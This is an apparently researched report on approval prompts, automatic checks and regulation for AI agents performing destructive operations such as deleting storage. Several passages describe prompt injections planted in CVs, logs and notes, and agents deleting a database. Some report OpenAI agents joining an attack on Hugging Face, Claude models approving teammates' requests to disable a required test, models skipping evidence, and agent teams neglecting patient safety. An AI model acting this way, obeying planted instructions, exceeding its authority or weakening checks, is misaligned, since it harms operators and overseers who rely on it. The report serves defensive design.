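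Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over this period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either. But the agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they couldn't tell whether reviewers were becoming careless or had good reason to trust the agents more. A company could find out by planting errors and checking whether its reviewers catch fewer of them over time.

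### Prompts that nobody can judge

Even an attentive approver will fail if the approval prompt leaves out what matters. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Confirmed harm was described in 158 of the reports, and the rest described attacks or flaws that could lead to it. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent.

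How users approved actions contributed to the accidents in 105 of the 290 reports (36%). In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user approved a prompt that didn't give enough information to decide well, and six reports involved both. Like other accident reports, these can't show how often approval fails, but they show that prompts often fail in two ways and that more careful reading would solve only one of them.

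The prompts in these reports showed commands but not their effects on files. A user who approves "python3 setup.py" agrees to run whatever setup.py contains, which could include deleting a home directory. The same weakness appeared in scalex.dev's game, where the threat players missed most often was "npm run analyze". This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The script's text was in the history just above the prompt, but 64.7% of players approved the command.

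Approvers can't rely on an agent to explain what an action will do, because an attacker may have taken control of the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV biased an agent helping to choose candidates. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and experts in a field sometimes did worse than others because they trusted the agent's procedure and didn't check its output. The study measured whether people noticed deception during a task, and did not focus on approval prompts. The researchers conclude that a good warning interrupts the work and takes little effort to verify.

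### Rules that users write in advance

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 research papers and open-source systems, argues that commercial agents give users two poor options, answering constant prompts or handing decisions to an AI reviewer they can't always control. People could instead decide in advance what an agent may do.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action themselves. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting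 something.

| Method | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% |
| AI model passes some actions on | 10 | 54% |
| User writes rules first | 11 | 40% |

The people who wrote rules did worst, mainly because they put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. They individually approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Their "never" rules blocked 31 actions without anyone having to read a prompt.

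Both groups with fewer prompts blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than the group that saw all 18, so simply cutting the number of prompts may let more of these actions through. However, 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue. Yan also assigned some of the later participants only to the rule-writing group, so assignment wasn't fully random.

Clear wording helped only up to a point. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the people asked to approve each one blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, though the tasks were very different. Yet 12 of the 34 people in that group let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do. The timesheet may have seemed worthless, and people might respond differently to a request to delete a customer database. For the worst operations, such as deleting every backup at once, a company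 is safer forbidding the agent to do them than having it ask for approval.

### Showing the consequence

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better approval screen improves decisions. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the approver can see the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier copying and to the user's original instruction.

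Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
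| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The final screen included a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The statement linked to the supporting log entries, but the approver had to decide whether the transfer broke the user's instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The benefit of also stating the consequence is uncertain, because only 20 people used each screen. Hossain and colleagues estimate that, after adjustment, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range is from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference in the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen.

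Half of the requests in the trial were malicious, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. An approver who sees one bad request in a thousand would probably catch a smaller share of them. But the trial suggests that better requests make a second approver more useful. If each person catches 76% of unsafe requests, two independent approvers catch 94%, an increase of 18 percentage points. If each person catches only 13.6%, a second approver adds 12 points.

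A program that describes an action's consequence can be wrong. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to produce these descriptions detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test. An approver who trusts a mistaken description could do worse than one who has to read the log, so the supporting evidence has to be easy to open.

Zhong and colleagues instead postponed the user's decision until the effects were visible. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes to files separate from the originals. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, then accepts or discards the changes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision, so a user who read the list could have rejected them.

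### What an approver needs to see

Take again the agent that was told to clear out unused storage and selected the volume with the customer database. A prompt that shows only "delete-volume" and an identifier gives the approver almost nothing to judge. A useful request would look more like this:

| What the approver sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Delete volume vol-42 | The exact command that the executor is holding |
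| It holds the customer database, and three programs read from it today | The storage system's own records |
| This cannot be undone: there is no snapshot or recycle bin | The storage system's own records |
| The operator asked: "Clear out unused storage" | The operator's exact words |
| The agent chose this volume because its name contains "old" | The log of the agent's searches and commands |

The approver can now see that the operator wanted to remove unused storage and that three programs are using this volume. Hossain and colleagues recommend repeating the user's instruction word for word so that the approver can compare the action with what the user wanted. They also recommend taking the details from a trusted record rather than from the agent.

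If the system can't tell whether a snapshot exists, the request should state that, because an approver might read a blank line as reassurance. The approver should also be able to open and check the list of programs within a few seconds, or they will probably skip it when busy.

Salerno and colleagues add that people need to know whether they can reverse an action, and that a system shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. For example, an engineer who has approved nine deletions of test volumes hasn't agreed to the deletion of a production volume.

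They also recommend letting the approver refuse either a single action or a whole approach. If the approver refuses to let the agent delete vol-42, the agent might try to empty the volume instead. The approver therefore needs one button that refuses this command and another that forbids removing the data by any means, and the storage system has to enforce the second choice.

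## Combining automatic checks and human approvers for AI agents

Denying an agent's request to delete vol-42 works only if the agent has no other way to delete it, and an agent that uses its operator's login usually has several other ways. Designs published in 2026 therefore restrict what the agent can do alone, use fixed rules to decide most requests, and send the rest to people.

### Deleting the volume through an agent

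Suppose the engineer again tells an agent to clear out unused storage. Most of the procedure is the same as for a human, but the agent now logs in under its own identity, so the storage system can apply stricter rules to it than to the engineer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues rule out letting agents at Google use their developers' standing credentials, because a single bad prompt could then take down services worldwide. Instead, an agent gets access only when a task needs it.

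The system also has to identify the person the agent is working for. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Microsoft does this for network equipment in hundreds of data centres. Each command carries both the agent's identity and the person's, and the system allows only what both of them may do in the circumstances. If the engineer may delete volumes but the agent may only read about them, the agent can't delete one. The person has to be logged in, so an agent handling an incident at night can get stuck.

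*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice for scientists who share research computers. Its agents run under the user's identity, so the facility can trace every job to a user and no agent can exceed that user's permissions. This is simpler, and may be enough where a mistake mostly wastes computing time, but it rules out stricter limits for agents than for their users.

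When an agent asks to delete vol-42, the storage system first performs a dry run, which shows that the deletion would remove the volume and data that three programs are reading. A fixed check then rejects the request without human review, because the company doesn't let agents delete volumes that are in use. If the volume were idle and would go to a recycle bin, the checks would let the deletion run. A person has to judge the request only if the volume is idle and has no other copy, since it might be an archive that the accountant opens once a year.

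The checks must also take other agents into account. In *KedgeFlow*, a design for controlling agents, He and Yu (2026) describe a service that runs on three machines and needs at least two. Two agents each get approval to take a different machine out of service. Either action would be safe alone, but together they break the service. To prevent this, the system has to count other approved actions that haven't finished, which KedgeFlow does not yet do.

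When a request goes to human approvers, the engineer who started the agent can confirm that they intended the deletion. That doesn't count as independent approval, just as GitHub doesn't count the approval of whoever asked Copilot for a change. The system should also treat all of one person's agents as that person, so that one agent can't approve another's request.

The colleague's approval has to come through a channel that agents can't use. KedgeFlow ignores any approval that the agent supplies itself, such as "approved=true" in its output. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) proposes making an administrator touch a physical security key when risky commands arrive so quickly that an agent is probably sending them. A touch proves that a person is present, but not that they have read the request.

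The Microsoft system is stricter still, because its agents can't start a request for multi-party approval. An agent that has found a fix hands it to a playbook, a fixed series of steps that people have already written, reviewed and tested. Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised changes, and the system detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. The agents seem to have stayed within the rules, but these figures don't measure whether they always chose the right playbook.

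### Google's autonomy levels

Google varies the amount of human approval with the agent's record and the situation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels:

| Level | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Handles unfamiliar incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 1: assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| 2: partial autonomy | Software | Person | Software | Person |
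| 3: high autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| 4: full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software |

A human approves the agent's actions at level 2. At level 3, the agent may act alone, but only in specific, well-defined situations. At level 4, it could also plan a series of steps for an incident that no playbook covers, watch the results and reverse its own changes.

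To move up, an agent has to perform well on past incidents for which human experts have confirmed the right response. The agent must name the exact program and version, and a vague suggestion to "rollback" counts as wrong.

Google's agent for responding to alerts, AI Operator, investigates the problem and chooses a remedy, but it can't change production itself. It sends the request to a separate system called Actus, which handles it in several steps:

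1. Actus gives the agent a list of available tools, such as one for diverting traffic and one for adding capacity.
2. It turns the agent's choice into an exact plan.
3. It performs a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and looks for conflicting actions already under way.
4. It carries out the plan or holds it for a person.
5. It checks whether the action succeeded.

Google's automatic checks include verifying that other machines have room for traffic before an agent or person diverts it. The checks are the same for both and don't depend on the agent's reasoning.

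In the fourth step, Actus can override the level the agent requested. If an agent requests level 3, which would let it act alone, but the risk score is high or production is behaving unusually, Actus lowers the request to level 2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. This lets engineers focus on the requests that seem dangerous. However, those requests will tend to arrive when production is already in trouble and engineers are busiest, and engineers never see a danger that the risk score misses.

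Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw level 3 from all agents at once. This could stop an agent restarting one group of servers after another. It would not have saved the PocketOS database, which was deleted within nine seconds.

### What runs at each level

In January 2026, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas wrote that an engineer at Google still confirmed each change an agent proposed. DEV Community's *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint* dates the white paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues to 28 May, and by then some agents no longer had to wait:

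| Level | What Google uses it for |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gathering data about an alert and suggesting a likely cause |
| 2 | AI Operator's remedies for critical operations |
| 3 | AI Operator's remedies for minor incidents |

AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but this is little evidence of how well it would handle deletions, because none of the standard remedies that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas list deletes data. Those remedies are diverting traffic, returning to an earlier version, restarting and adding capacity.

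Level 2 also requires only one person. The engineer on duty can comment on each step of AI Operator's investigation, then approve the remedy it proposes. An engineer who steers the agent towards an action and then approves it has in effect acted alone. That is acceptable for a restart, but for a deletion the company should also require a colleague's approval, as Google does when a person asks to delete data.

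### Refusing deletions outright

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes a stricter design for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across a group of machines. It assumes that an attacker has taken complete control of the agent. What the agent may do depends on the kind of action and on where it takes place:

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
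|---|---|---|---|
| Read information | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Propose a change | Runs | Runs | Runs, but a person reviews the proposal |
| Make a change | Runs | Runs and notifies people | Needs approval |
| Delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

The Kubernetes server that receives the agent's commands refuses the deletion, even if the agent has stolen a login token and bypassed the other checks. The agent can still propose the deletion as an edit to the files that describe the system. If a person accepts the edit, other software carries out the deletion.

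A company that copied the paper's sample rule would still have gaps. The rule covers programs but not storage volumes, so it wouldn't protect vol-42. It also applies only to the agents' own accounts, but in the full design, separate tools hold the credentials and send commands for the agents. Podala Narasimha specifies that the rules must cover those tools too.

The design also limits repeated actions. If an agent keeps restarting a program when the real problem is a failing database, a circuit breaker stops the agent after a set number of attempts and hands the incident to a person.

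Refusing deletions outright does little harm because they are seldom urgent, but refusing restarts would do much more because an agent could often end an outage with one. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so it is unknown how many attacks the design would stop or how much it would slow people down.

### Whether an AI can be one of the approvers

An AI approver can answer within seconds at any hour and doesn't tire as people do. Anthropic's classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than human testers did. GitHub already lets administrators count Copilot's approval of code, and cancels that approval if anyone adds to the code afterwards.

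The main objection to AI approvers is that they may share the mistakes of the agents they check, especially if both run on the same model. Suppose an AI approver misses 10% of errors when it judges independently, but its similarity to the requesting agent leads it to the same verdict in half of all cases. By the earlier formula, it catches 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the agent's errors. A person who misses half of all errors when judging independently, but shares the agent's verdict in only a tenth of cases, also catches 45%. A company therefore has to test both on mistakes its own agents make, rather than choose between them on general accuracy.

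Google requires teams to isolate the AI that writes code from the AI that tests or reviews it, so that the reviewer doesn't adopt the writer's assumptions. This should help, but two isolated copies of one model may still miss the same errors.

Agents may also be too willing to help one another. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents joined although they recognised that it was outside their task. The evaluation group METR attributed this partly to a general inclination to help their peers.

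Wu and colleagues tested how 19 models behave in teams. The leading models refused nearly all unsafe requests from a single teammate. But some gave way when the teammate made the change itself and asked only for approval, which is an approver's usual situation. In one follow-up test, teammates wanted to switch off a required software test:

| Who backed the request | Claude Opus 5.5 approved |
|---|---|
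| One teammate | 22% of runs |
| Four, eight or sixteen teammates | 43–48% |
| One teammate, with fifteen neutral ones present | 8% |

Claude Fable 5.1 never approved the request with one teammate, but it approved in 11% of runs when sixteen teammates backed the request. A large neutral team did not raise the approval rate, so the increase came from the teammates' support. Two OpenAI models and one Google model never approved. A company that uses an AI approver should therefore keep other agents' opinions out of the approver's input.

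An AI approver can also skip evidence when it has a lot to review. In another test, Wu and colleagues had models check their teammates' logs, one of which had incriminating entries deleted. They counted how often a model opened only some of the logs, missed the deletion and still made a claim about all of them. The two Claude models did this in 74% of runs with sixteen teammates, but never with one or four. The two OpenAI models opened every log. Leading models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log, so the approval system could give an AI one request at a time and not accept its vote until it has opened the evidence.

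### How teams of agents check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why teams of agents can act less safely than one agent. They gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. They tested five Claude models and ran most combinations about 30 times.

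One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. They could not meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just 27 patients and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445. The researchers could therefore see which goal the agents sacrificed.

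With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most about five points with the other two models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. So a company can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

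Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, discover that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher on average. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference was four points. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

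The researchers then tried several remedies. In some versions, a programmer agent couldn't finish a piece of work until a dedicated reviewer, another programmer or the manager had approved it. In some runs, the reviewer was told to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap, and neither did a group chat.

It worked better to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. Having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start also helped. For sepsis, the improvements over an ordinary team were:

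| Change to the team | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Written safety requirements | 15 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Both | 32 points |

The combination was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, though teams running on Opus 4.6 still scored eight points below the single agent. In a third set of tasks, writing proposals for consulting clients, a similar combination gave the best results with Opus 4.1.

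Like the reviewers that didn't help, an AI that approves one command at a time may confirm that the command is correct and assume that somebody else has considered the consequences. The study suggests making the approver explicitly responsible for the effect on the whole system. Unlike the safety lead, it should only be able to refuse commands. If it could also change production, it would need its own approver.

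These findings come from one family of models doing jobs with deliberately conflicting goals. Allowing or refusing a deletion is a simpler decision, and an AI approver may do better at it.

### Using an AI reviewer without giving it a vote

A company can benefit from an AI's judgment without counting it towards the quorum. In KedgeFlow, a separate trusted program evaluates a model's opinion as one piece of evidence under a fixed policy, and the opinion can't authorise anything by itself.

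An AI reviewer can choose which requests people see. Suppose it flags 90% of wrong requests and 1% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 deletion requests, one of them wrong, it will flag about 11. If a person reads only those, about one in 12 will be wrong instead of one in 1,000, so the person has more reason to read carefully.

This arrangement is sensible for deletions that go to a recycle bin. If the deletion is irreversible, a person should still see every request, because one wrong request in ten gets past the AI. The system could hide the AI's result until the person has voted. Otherwise, the person may check less carefully, as early-career nurses did when they knew that a second nurse would check after them.

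### Whether agents should hold break-glass access

The argument for giving agents emergency access is that they can start work immediately. Engineers in Google's core infrastructure group typically have five minutes to acknowledge an alert, according to Carlesso and Medrano Llamas. In an outage that costs $5,000 a minute, the company may lose $25,000 before anyone starts work.

But an agent can save much of that time without emergency powers. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes a fault in the service behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. An agent diagnosed the problem, ruled out the alternatives and recommended what to do in under 14 minutes. The engineer on duty read the report and replied with one sentence. Of that agent's tool calls, 96.9% read information. At Google, suggesting a likely cause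 to the engineer shortened the time to mitigate an incident by 10%.

The review that follows break-glass access may deter an engineer from misusing it, but it won't deter an agent. An agent can also do far more damage than a person before anyone reviews the log.

An AI agent may also misread the emergency. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates AI as superhuman at reading logs but says it still struggles to tell causes from correlations. An attacker could also invent an emergency, since agents read logs and tickets that outsiders can influence. In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, an attacker plants an instruction in a log for any agent reading it to free up capacity by shutting down a shop's checkout.

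Agents shouldn't be able to grant emergency access to others. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) warns that people may ask agents for extra privileges during an incident, when urgency and social pressure make exceptions seem normal.

Two of the published designs reserve break-glass access for people. In the Microsoft system, engineers can connect directly to a network device only through break-glass access, and agents can't connect directly at all. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a system in which a person signs each emergency override with credentials that agents can't obtain.

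A middle option is to approve certain reversible actions in advance. Two engineers could agree that an agent may restart a server, divert traffic, cut off access to exposed data or move a volume to the recycle bin. They would also limit how many of these actions it may take per hour, because even reversible actions can cause an outage if a hundred happen at once. The agent could then act immediately during an emergency. Microsoft's playbooks and Google's level 3 work this way.

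For any irreversible operation, the agent can prepare the exact request and alert the approvers while it keeps investigating. By the earlier calculation, waiting up to ten minutes for an approver can be worthwhile even in a costly outage.

People also need to be able to work without the agents. *AI in SRE: Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations*, by Malesevic and Heiser, requires a backup for each agent and contingency plans for AI failures. But their white paper with Papapanagiotou and a fourth colleague also calls it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that don't scale, and recommends that engineers concentrate on designing safeguards. These aims are hard to reconcile, because an engineer who hasn't repaired a system by hand for a year will be slow to use break-glass access when the agents are down, unless the company holds regular drills without the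 agents.

### Whether human approval is temporary

Google expects to stop needing much of its human approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say level 2 occurs either because a safety check has failed or as a short-lived stage in which people come to trust the safeguards. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas likewise expect engineers to stop confirming every change as confidence in the agents grows. One reason is the volume of code. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that reviewers can't keep up with a four- to tenfold increase by reading line by line, and that those who try will end up approving code they haven't properly read. They propose that people review designs, intentions and policies instead.

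Malik and colleagues argue that an agent should never be able to authorise a high-risk operation itself, however good its record, because it may respond differently to the same situation next time.

An agent's good record provides more evidence about common actions than about rare ones. If an agent performs 3,000 restarts without a mistake, the company can be about 95% confident that the agent's error rate for restarts is below one in a thousand. If the agent requests two irreversible deletions a month, collecting the same evidence would take 125 years. Tests on a copy of the system can provide more cases, but the copy may lack whatever causes the real mistake, as Atlassian's did. Dropping approval for restarts therefore makes sense long before dropping it for deletions.

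Approval becomes less valuable against honest mistakes as automatic checks improve. If the checks stop 90% of wrong requests to delete an unprotected volume, an approver who catches half of the rest saves an average of 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $100 per request, which just covers the assumed cost of asking. If the checks stop 99%, the approver saves $10. On these figures, Google's approach would eventually make sense even for some irreversible deletions.

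The average is a poor guide when one mistake could close the company. It also leaves out thieves and insiders, who will look for a harmful request that the checks allow. KedgeFlow authorised a harmful action when He and Yu gave it a deliberately permissive policy, even though its enforcement worked as designed. A company that stops requiring approval for agents' actions should therefore still require a second person to approve changes to the rules that govern those actions.

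## What standards and laws require

Some standards and laws require two people for certain operations, or provide for an emergency override that leaves a record. Most were written before AI agents could delete a database, so it is often unclear how they apply when an agent makes or approves the request.

### NIST's provisions

The most detailed rules are in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security measures in which NIST describes dual authorization. It lists basic controls, each with numbered enhancements that strengthen it. AC-3, for example, makes a system enforce its access rules, and AC-3(2) adds a second person. Five enhancements matter most for destructive operations:

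| Enhancement | What it covers | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Privileged commands and other actions | "two authorized individuals" |
| CP-9(7) | Deleting or destroying backups | "two qualified individuals" |
| CM-5(4) | Changing system components | Two qualified people |
| AU-9(5) | Moving or deleting audit records | Two people |
| AC-3(10) | Overriding access controls in an emergency | Nobody else, but the system records the override |

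The organisation decides which commands, backups, components and records these rules cover. It could adopt AC-3(2), list only the command that deletes every backup at once, and comply even though one engineer can still delete the customer database alone.

AC-3(2) also leaves open whether the requester counts as one of the two individuals, so a request may need one colleague's approval or two.

CP-9(7) sets a higher standard for the people involved. According to myctrl.tools' *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, both need the expertise to judge whether the deletion fits the organisation's policies. An approver who approves a request without understanding it would not qualify. Cloudaware's *AU-9(5) Protection of Audit Information* shows that an organisation can require two people for moving audit records as well as for deleting them, which is useful because an intruder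 could hide a log by moving it where nobody checks.

In an older version of NIST's AC-3(2), which Tenable's *AC-3(2)* reproduces, organisations did not require dual authorization when public or environmental safety needed an immediate response. The current version is less definite and has organisations consider the risk of requiring it in such cases. AC-3(10) separately provides for "an audited override of automated access control mechanisms", under conditions and by roles that the organisation defines, but sets no deadline for reviewing the audit record.

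### Who has to follow these rules

US federal agencies must use the catalogue but don't have to adopt all of it. An agency rates each system as low, moderate or high impact, starts with the matching baseline (a standard set of controls) and adjusts it. nist-mapper's *CP-9* shows that CP-9(7) is in none of the three baselines, and neither are the other four enhancements. An agency can therefore let one person delete the backups of even a high-impact system unless it chooses to add CP-9(7). The high baseline does require the agency to keep critical backups separately and to test restoring from them.

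Private companies can use the catalogue voluntarily, and NIST describes the controls in it as "flexible and customizable". The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e* sets out a requirement for dual authorization of critical or sensitive operations that affect controlled unclassified information (government information that is sensitive but not secret). This requirement binds a contractor only if a federal agency includes it in the contract.

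The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, also binds companies through contracts. It covers businesses that store, process or transmit card data. When staff handle unencrypted encryption keys by hand, it requires dual control, so that no one person knows a whole key or is able to use it alone. The rule doesn't apply if hardware manages the keys without showing them to staff. It also doesn't require a second person to approve deleting a database.

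The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires emergency access to patient data but not multi-party approval. Most health-care providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them must have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information in an emergency. A hospital could meet this requirement with a break-glass button or sealed emergency accounts. Because the requirement is about obtaining information, it doesn't justify giving anyone emergency power to delete it.

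### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The law defines "high-risk" by what a system is for. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

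None of this generally requires a person to approve an action beforehand. A stop button would satisfy one part of the article, but it would be too slow to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS. The article also requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy. A regulator might therefore expect prior approval for irreversible actions, although the article doesn't list any such actions.

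The article explicitly requires two people in one case, remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Before an organisation acts on a match, "at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. If a venue's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned people, two members of staff must each confirm the match before anyone turns the visitor away.

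One of the two required people may be the person operating the system, according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, so the venue needs only one other person. The word "separately" is harder to satisfy because it calls for an independent check, which the nurses in Westbrook's hospital study rarely performed. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

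The two people verify the identification but not the action that follows. If a similar rule covered the agent's proposed deletion of vol-42, two people would have to confirm that the volume was unused, but one person could then decide to delete it.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification and critical infrastructure. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed this, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

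### Why most production operations fall outside it

If an AI agent that manages storage counts as high-risk, it would most plausibly do so as critical infrastructure, which includes digital infrastructure, roads, water, gas, heating and electricity. But according to the Austrian regulator RTR, an AI system in these sectors is high-risk only if it is a safety component. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

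The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show where the line falls:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Managing trouble tickets for digital infrastructure |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions about shutting down parts of an electricity grid | Warning a grid's control centre of a likely outage, as one precaution among several |
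| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Predicting the load on a computer network |

An agent that deletes unused storage for a software company resembles the systems in the right-hand column. Deleting the wrong volume could ruin the company, but the agent has no direct safety function. The Act mainly addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company's loss of its own data often affects none of them.

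It is less clear whether an agent is high-risk if it can delete data that a hospital or power company needs to operate safely. The Commission's guidelines, which are still a draft, give no example of such an agent. A company using one would have to examine what the agent does, because running on a cloud platform doesn't by itself make it high-risk.

### American guidance on agents

US agencies published guidance on agents in October 2026. It uses "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", as an executive order of 29 September required, so its "SI agents" include what other organisations call AI agents.

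NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Companies that use such agents may apply them too. The technical controls include giving an agent only the access its task needs, restricting its network connections, and building ways to stop it quickly. Designers should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. These controls do not include approval by one or more people.

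The guidance would still cover an agent that bypassed an approval rule. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, including those meant to ensure human oversight. If an outsider planted an instruction to bypass approval, NIST, NSA and CISA would not treat that as the primary cause of a control incident, because the agent was following an instruction. A company investigating a wrongful deletion would therefore need to know what the agent had read as well as what it did.

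NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 controls to particular kinds of system. It has proposed one for single agents and another for groups of agents, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but as of October 2026 it had released only an annotated outline for a different category, predictive AI. The agent overlays could specify which of an agent's commands need dual authorization and who may give it.

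Another NIST project deals with how systems identify agents and decide what they may do. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST has published a concept paper on the subject and invited finance, health-care and education organisations to describe the difficulties of using agents. This work could help a storage system distinguish an engineer from the engineer's agent, but a concept paper doesn't require anyone to appoint an approver.

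### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's guidance deals with approvals most directly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May and June. The framework recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as "permanently deleting data". It also recommends approval for high-stakes actions and for unusual ones, such as opening a database outside the agent's task.

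The framework calls for human approval without setting a number of approvers, so a permission prompt that the operator answers would fit its description. In one of its case studies, the Chinese company Tencent requires approval before its coding agent, CodeBuddy, runs a shell command. That approval can be permanent for a project or a command, although the software prompts again if a later command looks suspicious. This is much weaker than a single-use approval from a colleague.

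IMDA says approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and that a company can require the approver of a high-risk action to write down a reason. If nobody can reach the approver, the system should refuse the action by default. IMDA also suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or very fast answers may mean that they aren't reading the requests. Planting errors in requests to see whether approvers catch them would be a more reliable test.

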